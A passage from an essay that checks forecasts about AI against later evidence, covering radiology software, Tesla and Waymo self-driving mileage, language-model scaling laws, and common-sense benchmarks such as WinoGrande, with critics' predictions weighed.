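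More experience seems to help when it is more varied. Suleman and colleagues observed smaller losses in performance among systems whose developers had used data from several hospitals. In one study of multiple sclerosis, adding artificial examples of lesions to the training data raised the AUC on outside scans from 0.836 to 0.933. Varied data also helped OpenAI's speech recogniser. But Mousa reports that developers of scan-reading systems often leave out images that are blurry, dark or taken at an odd angle, along with cases on which experts disagree. Adding more images chosen this way would teach a system little about difficult cases.

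### Was the software held back?

Hinton could fairly blame some of the delay on factors other than the software's accuracy. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A 2012 study that Mousa cites found that radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, so even software that interpreted images perfectly would have left them most of their job.

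Mammography is a useful test of how much these barriers matter, because regulators and insurers removed some of them early. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and in 2001 Medicare began paying extra for its use. By 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of US mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Good trial results, approval and payment therefore didn't ensure that the software would help radiologists find more cancer. The software was crude compared with a neural network, so modern systems may not fail in the same way.

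People also have trouble combining their judgement with a machine's. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines software that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Using the software alone would be a mistake, because it and the radiologists miss different nodules. If their misses were independent, together they would overlook only 0.5% (5% of 10%). In practice, software can make people who read scans less accurate. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that there was no cancer. Langlotz also says, in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every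 finding.

Few systems are allowed to work without a physician. One is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It can be used only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it requires two photographs of a set quality. If glare or poor focus spoils them, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist. Its maker also takes liability for errors when clinics follow these rules. Regulators and insurers were evidently willing to accept a machine's diagnosis under such conditions. But IDx-DR is dependable partly because it excludes difficult cases, which Hinton had expected machines to handle well with more experience.

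Within five years, deep learning beat radiologists at detecting some single conditions in tests, which met a narrow reading of Hinton's forecast that it would "do better than radiologists." But Hinton later said he meant that radiologists would stop reading scans, and that had not happened after five years or ten.

### Six billion miles, then ten

In its 2016 plan, Tesla expected regulators around the world to approve self-driving after about six billion miles. Most of its cars' relevant experience since then has come from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. According to TeslaMagz, the system had driven more than seven billion miles by January 2026. It was then adding about 14 million miles a day, or a billion every ten weeks, so it probably passed six billion in the autumn of 2025.

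Worldwide approval did not follow, and Tesla also missed its promise to offer unsupervised driving by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* quotes his reason, that reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) points out that Musk was commenting on the plans of a rival, Nvidia. He had a reason to choose a high threshold, because it made Nvidia look years behind.

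The long tail is a real problem, but it is also a reason to doubt that any particular number of miles will be enough. If one type of hazard turns up once in 100 million miles, ten billion miles would contain about 100 examples, which may well be enough to learn from. But suppose there are also a million other types that each turn up once in a trillion miles. A car would meet one of them every million miles on average, but ten billion miles would contain examples of only about 1% of them. For the other 99%, the car would have to work out what to do from experience of other situations. Nobody knows how real hazards divide between these two groups, so ten billion was a guess.

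Tesla passed the new figure within months. Carscoops reported in May 2026 that the total had reached 10.03 billion miles, including 3.7 billion in cities, and that an unsupervised version for owners still seemed a long way off. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* reported that the total was growing by 29 million miles a day in late April, double the rate in January.

Basenor's *Tesla FSD Approaching 9 Billion Miles* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells car accessories, reports a Tesla commentator's defense that Musk meant miles people drive by hand, which Tesla then uses for training. This is possible, since Musk did write "training data". But outsiders would find it much harder to check how much human driving Tesla has trained on than to follow the supervised total on its website.

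A bigger problem with the claim is that Musk wrote that ten billion miles were needed, not that they would be enough. If Tesla passed twenty billion miles and still fell short, the claim could still be true. A company that achieved safe unsupervised driving with far fewer miles would refute it.

### Waymo's two hundred million

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, is the obvious candidate for a system that experience made dependable. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million autonomous miles on public roads and about one year to drive the next ten million. By August 2026 its cars had driven just over 200 million miles, or 2% of Musk's figure, and it led the US in paid driverless rides.

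Waymo succeeded with a different approach, rather than by learning faster from the same kind of experience. Its cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as cameras. They follow detailed maps and operate only in areas that the company has prepared. The company also trains its system in simulation, so road miles understate the system's experience. Musk could reasonably reply that ten billion miles is the figure for a car that relies on cameras and can drive anywhere, but that claim is narrower than the one he made.

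Extra sensors can also fix some failures that more driving data can't. If glare hides a pedestrian from every camera, training on another billion miles of video won't make the pedestrian visible, and the car can at best learn to slow down when it can't see. Carscoops links to a report that federal investigators had widened an inquiry into Tesla's system after visibility failures.

Tesla has adopted part of Waymo's approach by running its own taxis in limited areas. In July 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's first large total for driving without supervision. The total had passed a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, though Kothari could not tell whether this included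 supervised ones. The fleet had grown from about a dozen cars in June 2025 to more than 1,300. For one week in October, Tesla's taxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, but Lambert (2026) calculated in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally.

These cars clearly cope with ordinary driving, since they carry passengers all day with nobody at the wheel. Their record is too short to judge how they handle rare events. On American roads, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have an 88% chance of covering ten million miles without a death, so even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence about fatal crashes. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 miles is weaker still, and Tesla decides which incidents are notable. Waymo's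 200 million miles are about the minimum needed to compare deaths, since average drivers would cause two or three over that distance.

Regulation explains some of the pattern. Most of Tesla's taxis operate in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. But regulation can't be the main reason Tesla owners in Texas still have to watch the road in their own cars. Liability may be part of the reason, because a company that tells owners to stop watching can no longer blame them for a crash. That liability would be expensive only if Tesla expects a fair number of crashes, so the problem is partly technical. In October, Dow (2026) noted in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla might deliver its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, to customers by the end of the year, but that the buyers would not be able to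 use them.

The six-billion-mile forecast was not met, because the cars drove that far without gaining worldwide approval. The ten-billion-mile claim is too vague to score for Tesla, since it included no prediction of what would happen once the cars had driven that far. Waymo's service is strong evidence against it as a claim about self-driving in general.

In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) reports that Waymo has called the attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a fully self-driving one a "false summit", a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. Bar-Hillel gave the same warning about the last 20% of translation. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying this about a competitor, and Tesla's taxi service is growing much faster than Waymo's did at the same stage. A better test of Musk's approach will come when Tesla lets owners stop watching the road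 in places the company has not prepared.

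## Did common sense emerge as language models grew?

Language models learn from text about nearly everything people do, while scan-reading networks learn from scans and self-driving systems learn from driving. In the late 2010s, some researchers began to expect that a large enough program trained only to predict text would pick up common sense along the way. Nobody would have to write the facts down, as Lenat's staff had, or even decide which facts mattered.

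### What a next-word predictor has to learn

Like the n-gram programs, a language model gives a probability to every word that could come next, though it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of *p*, the loss, or penalty for a bad prediction, is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.07 bits at 95%.

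Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, explained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) how this exercise could force a model to absorb everyday facts. Branwen wrote the essay after OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network anyone had trained. It describes the stages that a model goes through, with a rough loss per character of text for each:

- Guessing at random costs 8 bits. Learning that *e* is more common than *z*, and that a space comes every five characters or so, cuts this to about 5.
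- Learning which words exist brings the loss down to 3 or 4 bits.
- Learning which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it below 3.
- At about 2 bits, the model has enough grasp of word order to write "Jefferson was President after Washington", though it sometimes writes the reverse.
- Between 1 and 2 bits, a few sentences in a row can pass for a person's. But the model may call someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead.

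Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits and argued that the remaining difference includes everything we would call common sense.

A model learns the early lessons quickly because they help with nearly every word, while later ones help only occasionally. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit at that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, this is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. The fact that a freezer keeps ice cream from melting affects the average loss even less, because few texts depend on it. But once a model has learned the easy patterns, most of its remaining errors are like these, and it can reduce the loss further only by learning the facts.

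A model could also try to memorise its training text. Branwen thought this would work at first, since a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. But the internet contains far more sums than that, so the procedure eventually becomes the cheaper option. GPT-3's arithmetic gives this idea partial support. With some worked examples to follow, it was right every time on two-digit addition, 80% of the time on three digits, about 25% on four and about 10% on five. It had clearly learned something about addition, but a person who knew the procedure wouldn't get worse that fast. (The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens probably made the task harder.)

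This is the main argument for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that scaling known methods is enough to produce general abilities, including common sense. In Branwen's strong version, once researchers have a type of network that scales well, they can simply train larger ones, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict varied data. Branwen attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, whose researchers supposedly expected to invent many separate parts of a mind, each of which could then be scaled.

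Branwen had not found the argument convincing before the results came in. It shows that a perfect predictor of text would need common sense, but a real model might need more text than exists, need to be absurdly large, or keep absorbing facts without learning to reason with them. A follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), gives a reason to take the last possibility seriously. Facts reduce the loss a lot, while reasoning rarely helps to predict the next token, so a model will memorise an enormous number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile.

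### How much text, and how large a model?

According to Digital Trends, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2015 that Google's work on "thought vectors" could give computers common sense in the next few years. Thought vectors represent the meaning of language as lists of numbers. Other reports at the time gave his timeline as within a decade. In a 2020 interview excerpted on Downes.ca, he agreed that common sense was still one of the very important capabilities to tackle, so by his own account it had not yet arrived.

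Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu tried to calculate how much data machines would need. Their group had already reported, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), that error falls with data along the curve error = a·N^(−b) in many fields. Most theoretical work had predicted a b of 0.5 or 1, but the group measured less than 0.1 for language models. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, extended these curves to targets that they chose with advice from specialists:

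| Task | Error in 2019 | Target | Increase in data | Increase in model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 4.9 bits per word | 3.6 bits | 100 times | 23 times |
| Predicting characters | 1.3 bits per character | 0.7 bits | 971 times | 456 times |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | 750 times | 90 times |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times |
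| Recognising images | 19.4% wrong | 5% | 81 times | 12 times |

The word predictor would need 77 billion words, which a single processor would take 84 years to go through once. One pass for the character predictor would take 9,600 years.

OpenAI passed the first of these amounts within a year. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. Branwen used OpenAI's formula to calculate its loss, which converts to about 3.5 bits per word or 0.58 bits per character, slightly better than both of Baidu's targets. The comparison is rough because the test texts differed and GPT-3 was a newer type of network. But Hestness and colleagues were right that language models could reach this level with far more data, and training on that much data turned out to be affordable.

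This result is a problem for Branwen's argument, though. If the conversion is even roughly right, GPT-3 already predicted text about as well as people are estimated to, but its common sense was plainly worse than a person's. This is probably because the loss is an average, so a model that beats people at guessing names, dates and stock phrases can still do worse on the rare words that depend on common sense.

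### Where the scaling laws had to stop

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss of a Transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3, depends on its size, its data and the computation spent on training. Each relationship follows the same kind of curve as long as the other two factors aren't holding the model back:

| What grows | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the loss |
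|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | About 9,000 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | About 1,500 times |
| Computation, spent optimally | 0.050 | About a million times |

Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the loss by only about 5%. But the improvement was very regular across models that differed in size by more than a millionfold, so a company could use the formula to estimate the loss it could reach on a given budget before training a model.

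Kaplan and colleagues also gave two reasons their laws had to break down eventually. The first is that nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss can't fall to zero. The second is that their own equations conflict. They had found that extra computation was best used mostly for a larger model, with the data growing only about sixfold for every thousandfold increase in computation. With so little added data, the law for data limits the loss to a slower fall than the law for computation predicts, so the two laws eventually contradict each other.

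"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that the steady improvement it had measured in larger models would break down by about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), though each figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. The paper conjectured that a model at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in human text. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the limit might have been close.

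GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted curve as computation increased another hundredfold. The conjectured trillion-token limit held up less well. In 2022 DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that developers should train models of a given size on far more data than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. Meta later trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and models have kept improving. So the limit seems to have come from one way of dividing computation between model size and data, and models could still learn more from human text.

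A scaling law also predicts only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and that smooth progress might hide sudden changes in ability. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for data from two measurable statistics of language, without fitting to models, and the result closely matches the measured curves. This explains why extra text lowers the loss at the rate it does, but not how much text a model needs to stop making common-sense errors such as recommending that someone dry a phone in the oven.

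Branwen was willing to guess about abilities. Judging by eye from OpenAI's graphs, the 2020 essay expected many tests to fall by 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times the size of GPT-3. It named WinoGrande, a test of common sense about pronouns. It also admitted that nobody knew which abilities would appear at which loss. (The essay says that GPT-3 halved the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2, but it appears to compare figures in different units. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter.)

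### A test designed to require common sense

WinoGrande is a larger and harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as a better test of machine intelligence than the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the history of the original challenge in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Several of them had helped create the challenge, including Ernest Davis, the critic of Cyc, who wrote most of its questions.

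Each question comes from a pair of nearly identical sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Readers choose correctly without noticing that they are choosing, as they do with Bar-Hillel's box and pen.

The pairing is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the nearest noun, or the subject of the sentence, will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Since the test uses one of the two at random, such a program would score about 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by associating words. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is too easy, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. A sentence in which women stop taking pills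 because "they" are pregnant is also too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. Once these clues were gone, Levesque reasoned, a program would have to use the knowledge that things don't fit into containers smaller than themselves.

Writing the sentences was harder than the designers had expected. Davis wrote about three pairs an hour, and many promising ones failed because the pronoun sounded wrong. The standard version of the test has only 273 sentences, which is enough to distinguish a person who scores 95% from a program that guesses but covers only a small part of common sense.

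In the only contest, held in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems. Most of the problems were passages from existing books and articles, which the organisers used as a first round because they were easier to collect than proper pairs. The best program scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge entered by hand, but their builders had entered only the facts needed for the published examples. This made the programs brittle, and they did no better than chance on new problems.

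Language models then solved the test within about a year. In 2018, systems based on BERT, an early language model, still did no better on one version of the test than a program that always gave the most common answer. In May 2019 a system scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and in November another scored 90.1%. Both were language models that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, on pronoun questions.

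The designers concluded that passing their test did not show common sense. They had several reasons:

- Word association was enough for 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and someone has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees.
- When another group scored the models more strictly and removed leftover clues, performance dropped significantly. Some of the knowledge may also have leaked in from the training data.
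- Models that chose the right noun often couldn't choose the right explanation for it.
- A model might use a fact only for the task it has practised. The rule about sizes is the same for packing a suitcase, pouring milk into a bottle or telling a robot how to load a box, and the test covers none of these.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted much of this in a 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence.

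The designers had believed that solving the sentences required common sense, and changed their minds when machines solved them. Kocijan and colleagues openly admitted their mistake, which was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. Their last objection is also easy to check, by testing whether a model can use the same fact in a different setting. Both points count against the suspicion that the designers would reject any test a machine passed, in which case they could never find common sense in one. Kocijan and colleagues also noted that the stricter scoring covered only fine-tuned models, so it doesn't settle what a model can learn from predicting text alone.

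### GPT-3 and Gopher

Without fine-tuning on pronoun questions, GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original sentences. OpenAI found some of them in the training data, but estimated that this made little difference. On WinoGrande, whose makers had filtered out many of the clues, GPT-3 scored 70.2%, or 77.7% when given worked examples. People score about 95% on the original sentences and 94% on WinoGrande. GPT-3's 18-point drop between two tests of the same skill suggests that a good part of its success depended on the clues.

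GPT-3's other results were uneven. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description, it scored 79.3%, while people score 95.6%. It did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured how much of this kind of performance came from clues in the answers. They gave four multiple-choice tests to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Their main control was to hide the question and have the model choose from the answers alone. If the answers contain no clues, the model should do no better than guessing.

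| Test | What it covers | Guessing | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, with the question | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | What happens next | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 93.9% |
| PIQA | How to do practical tasks | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 90.1% |
| Social IQa | People's feelings and motives | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 83.2% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 91.3% |

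Gopher scored 80.5% on PIQA, about 30 points above guessing, but only seven of those points came from reading the question. Someone who saw only the score would greatly overestimate its ability to reason about practical problems. The control, which gave Gopher the answers without the question, may be slightly too harsh, because some solutions are absurd whatever the problem is, and recognising them also takes some common sense. This doesn't affect WinoGrande and Social IQa, where Gopher did little better than guessing from the answers alone.

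Results also depended on how the evaluators ran the test. Changing the question format and scoring method moved a smaller model, with about 7 billion parameters, from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag. Adding facts from a hand-built store of common sense (not Lenat's Cyc) to the model's input did not improve its performance.

Larger models did better, even after allowing for clues. Li and colleagues compared six models trained on the same collection of text, and the WinoGrande score rose from 51.3% with 44 million parameters to 71.1% with 280 billion, about 6,400 times as many. Extending the trend, they estimated that matching people would take at least 1.4 trillion parameters on HellaSwag and over 100 trillion on the other three tests. They concluded that size alone was unlikely to be enough in the near future, and suggested training models directly on common sense, or giving them images or a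 physical body.

Their general conclusion is sounder than the numbers. On WinoGrande, the score rose by 6.5 points as the models grew from about 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and by another 6.5 from 7 to 280 billion. If every tenfold increase in size added as many points as it did over the first range, a model would match people at about 85 trillion parameters. At the second range's rate, it would need more than 100,000 trillion.

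An earlier projection for grammar had the same weakness. *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019) estimated how much text an older type of network would need to handle various grammatical constructions as well as people do. For one construction, the estimate was 10 billion tokens, 20 quadrillion tokens, or a 79-digit number of tokens, depending on which doubling of the training data was used to calculate the rate of improvement.

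OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that, given a few worked examples, it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, level with people, and 87.5% on WinoGrande. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders cannot check the estimate of 1.4 trillion parameters. No developer has announced a comparable model with 100 trillion parameters, so the larger estimates remain untested.

The model that came closest to meeting Branwen's forecast for WinoGrande was the best fine-tuned model in the table, which scored 91.3% with 11 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size he had suggested. Its developers trained it on several collections of common-sense questions, the kind of shortcut that scaling was supposed to make unnecessary.

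### Knowing a fact, using it and acting on it

People who say that language models have common sense may mean that the models know everyday facts, that they can apply those facts to situations described in unfamiliar wording, or that they apply them reliably when acting in the world. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

There is little doubt that language models have learned many commonsense facts. GPT-4's score on HellaSwag would be very hard to explain otherwise, and anyone can ask a current model whether ice melts in a hot pan. A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Branwen's 2022 follow-up repeats the slogan that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", because the model may answer correctly when asked another way.

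SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions first released in 2024, is a better test of whether models can apply their knowledge. In one question, someone drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while frying a crispy egg. The question gives the number of cubes for some of the minutes and an average, then asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. Arithmetic gives the wrong answer because the ice has melted. A small group of people averaged about 84% on the test, according to its makers. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 18% and its o1-preview about 42%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%.

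GPT-4o had surely learned that ice melts in a hot pan. It failed because it treated the question as the arithmetic problem it resembled. The later models didn't need to learn anything new about ice to do better. So the second claim was weak in 2024 and mostly true by the end of 2025, at least for short written puzzles. Odd failures still occur, such as Karpathy's example of the model that advises walking to the car wash.

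The third claim has the least support. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also charged $3 for cans of Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. If asked, Claude could have explained why few people would pay for a drink they could get free nearby. By December, when Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models and better tools, the shop had mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still talk Claude into bad deals. One shop is limited evidence, and models have improved since, but it does show that a system that scores well on written tests can still have serious failings over weeks of work.

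Measured against these claims, the ten-year version of Hinton's 2015 forecast did fairly well. By 2025, neural networks that represent language as lists of numbers had learned a vast range of everyday facts and could usually apply them in conversation. But if common sense also means behaving sensibly without supervision, the forecast failed. Hinton did not say which meaning he intended, at least in the reports of the time.

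### Was it size?

The Gopher results are the clearest evidence of the effect of size, because Li and colleagues compared models trained on the same collection of text. Increasing size alone raised the score on WinoGrande from near chance to 71%, but over the same range of sizes the score on Social IQa rose only from 42% to 50%. Size seems to have helped the models more with some parts of common sense than with others.

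After 2022, developers changed several things at once and often stopped publishing the sizes of their models, so the contributions are harder to separate. A few comparisons help:

- **Human feedback.** In 2022 OpenAI trained models called InstructGPT on examples and ratings from people. The raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This mostly measures how well a model follows instructions, so it suggests that feedback made existing knowledge easier to use.
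- **Reasoning training.** Developers reward a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem in writing. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early example, and its score on SimpleBench was more than twice GPT-4o's. OpenAI has not said how similar the two models are underneath, but both came out in the same year, and greater size is unlikely to explain most of the difference.
- **Tools and procedures.** In the second phase of the shop, Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was to make Claude look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A shop assistant with common sense would do this without a rule.

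Branwen anticipated part of this change. The 2022 follow-up predicted that parameter counts would stop rising for a while, as developers trained models of existing sizes on more data, and that there was much more to gain from having models reason in an "inner monologue". It also correctly suggested that automated mathematics might be close to a breakthrough.

Other forecasts in it failed. Branwen expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, but OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. In notes added to the page since then, Branwen calls this the most important wrong prediction. The page also links to a third party's evaluation from October 2024.

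Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a network misidentify it. In one of the 2022 forecasts, Branwen predicted that the largest vision models would overcome this brittleness simply by being large. According to the 2025 note, nobody has yet proved this, partly because researchers moved on to smaller models and abandoned the question.

Whether the scaling hypothesis was right about common sense therefore depends on which methods count as "known". If the hypothesis means that training ever larger networks to predict ever more text would be enough, then models did get better at using everyday facts, but much of the improvement after 2022 came from other methods, namely feedback and reasoning training. Branwen's 2020 essay, however, had already described a much larger model combined with planning and with learning from rewards on thousands of tasks, and developers have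 since built something similar. On this broader reading, the hypothesis was largely right about knowing and using facts. It had not yet been shown right about acting dependably when Anthropic's AI-run shop was selling Coke Zero beside a fridge that offered it for free.

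## How did forecasts that more data would not help fare?

In 1995, Lenat asked how a program could tell who "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and in the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". He wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions" (colocation is the tendency of words to appear near each other), but he thought a few facts about police and demonstrators would make the task trivial. He also wrote that the usual methods for machine learning and language understanding "would probably never scale up".

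Like Bar-Hillel's claim about the pen, this forecast has no end date, so the best verdict it can earn is that it still stands.

Lenat gave other examples. In one, Mary fills a teakettle with water and, once it whistles, pours the water into a cup. Translating this into Japanese requires different words for the cold and hot water. In another, a sentence describes resting bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock". The writer obviously meant "dock", although "sock" and "toes" often occur together.

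Current language models handle all of these, along with Bar-Hillel's box-and-pen sentence. Each success is weak evidence on its own, because these sentences or similar ones have been in print for decades. GPT-4's high score on WinoGrande is stronger evidence, because that test uses newer sentences of the same type.

How wrong Lenat was depends on what he meant by statistics. In 1995 the word mostly suggested counts of neighbouring words, and the sock sentence shows why those fail. A language model also learns from regularities in text, but it can use the whole sentence at once, along with the fact that socks are not wooden. So Lenat was right about the methods of his day but wrong to extend the point to anything a machine might learn from text, much as Church was about n-grams. He may also have been right that a program needs to know a few things about kettles, but he was wrong to think that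 people would have to type them in.

In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum also dismissed the hope that a neural net only needed to be big enough. No evidence contradicted them for about thirty years, and a researcher who took their advice at the time would not have missed much. They would have been right to predict that size would not be enough before 2010.

### The object on the table

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn" that pushing a table also moves an object on it. He believed that no text in the world explains this.

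Text-only models learned it soon afterwards. The first Llama 3 models, which Meta itself released in 2024, answer the question easily. They also get variations right, such as a cup on a tray that someone carries into another room. The variations matter because models could have learned the original example from a transcript of the interview.

LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone writes the fact down, but people write about its consequences, such as drinks spilling when someone bumps into a table. A model that has to predict many such passages benefits from learning what they have in common, so it can learn a fact that no sentence in the text states.

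The rest of LeCun's position has held up better. In the same interview, he expected machines to get physical common sense from data, by learning to predict video. He complained that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world, and that no AI system had as much common sense as a house cat. A question about a table can't settle whether he was right, since most of what a cat knows about physics shows in how it moves. His forecast would have been better if he had named something a cat does that no text-trained machine would do by a given date.

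### The grape juice and the bathing suit

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article about the model's failures. They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories to continue. In one, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained suit trousers go to court in a bathing suit. OpenAI never gave Marcus and Davis access, so they ran their 157 tests through someone else's account.

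The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* (2022) that the next model corrects each of the failures Marcus listed within a year or two. He tried a newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got five to seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. He gave it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran their whole list:

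| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They pointed out that Alexander had retried only old failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. For example, the 2020 version had correctly worked out that if there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven, but the 2022 version answered five. Retrying only failures can greatly overstate improvement. If a model's answers were coin flips, it would appear to fix half of its earlier failures on a second attempt without having improved.

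The rerun is not strong evidence of stagnation, though. With so few tests, chance alone could move the difference between the two years by about 13 points in either direction, so the results fit anything from a slight decline to a substantial improvement. Davis and Marcus also marked the answers themselves, and they marked strictly. They failed an answer that told a diner without a spoon to ask the waiter for one, because it also suggested asking for a fork to eat the soup with. But they acknowledged that the bizarre answers had become much rarer.

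GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it answered all fifteen prompts in Alexander's post correctly. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had added the examples to the training data. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* had raised a similar suspicion in 2022. It described a question about a meaningless correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and events in North Korea. GPT-3 had invented explanations for the correlation, but later it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason.

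Either a patch or the general drop in variability that Davis and Marcus noticed across their list would explain that. Alexander had tried a similar question alongside each GPT-2 failure and found no sign of patching. A reader who reworded a couple of the examples for GPT-4 reported that it did just as well on the new versions, where patches for individual questions would not have helped.

Marcus and Davis had not said that later models would keep failing these particular prompts. Marcus later complained, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, that Alexander had portrayed him as saying the failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. In 2020 he had written that GPT-2 was a clear sign that researchers should consider investing in different approaches. This would have been bad advice for getting rid of such blunders, because GPT-2's direct successors stopped making most of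 them.

### A bet that nobody would take

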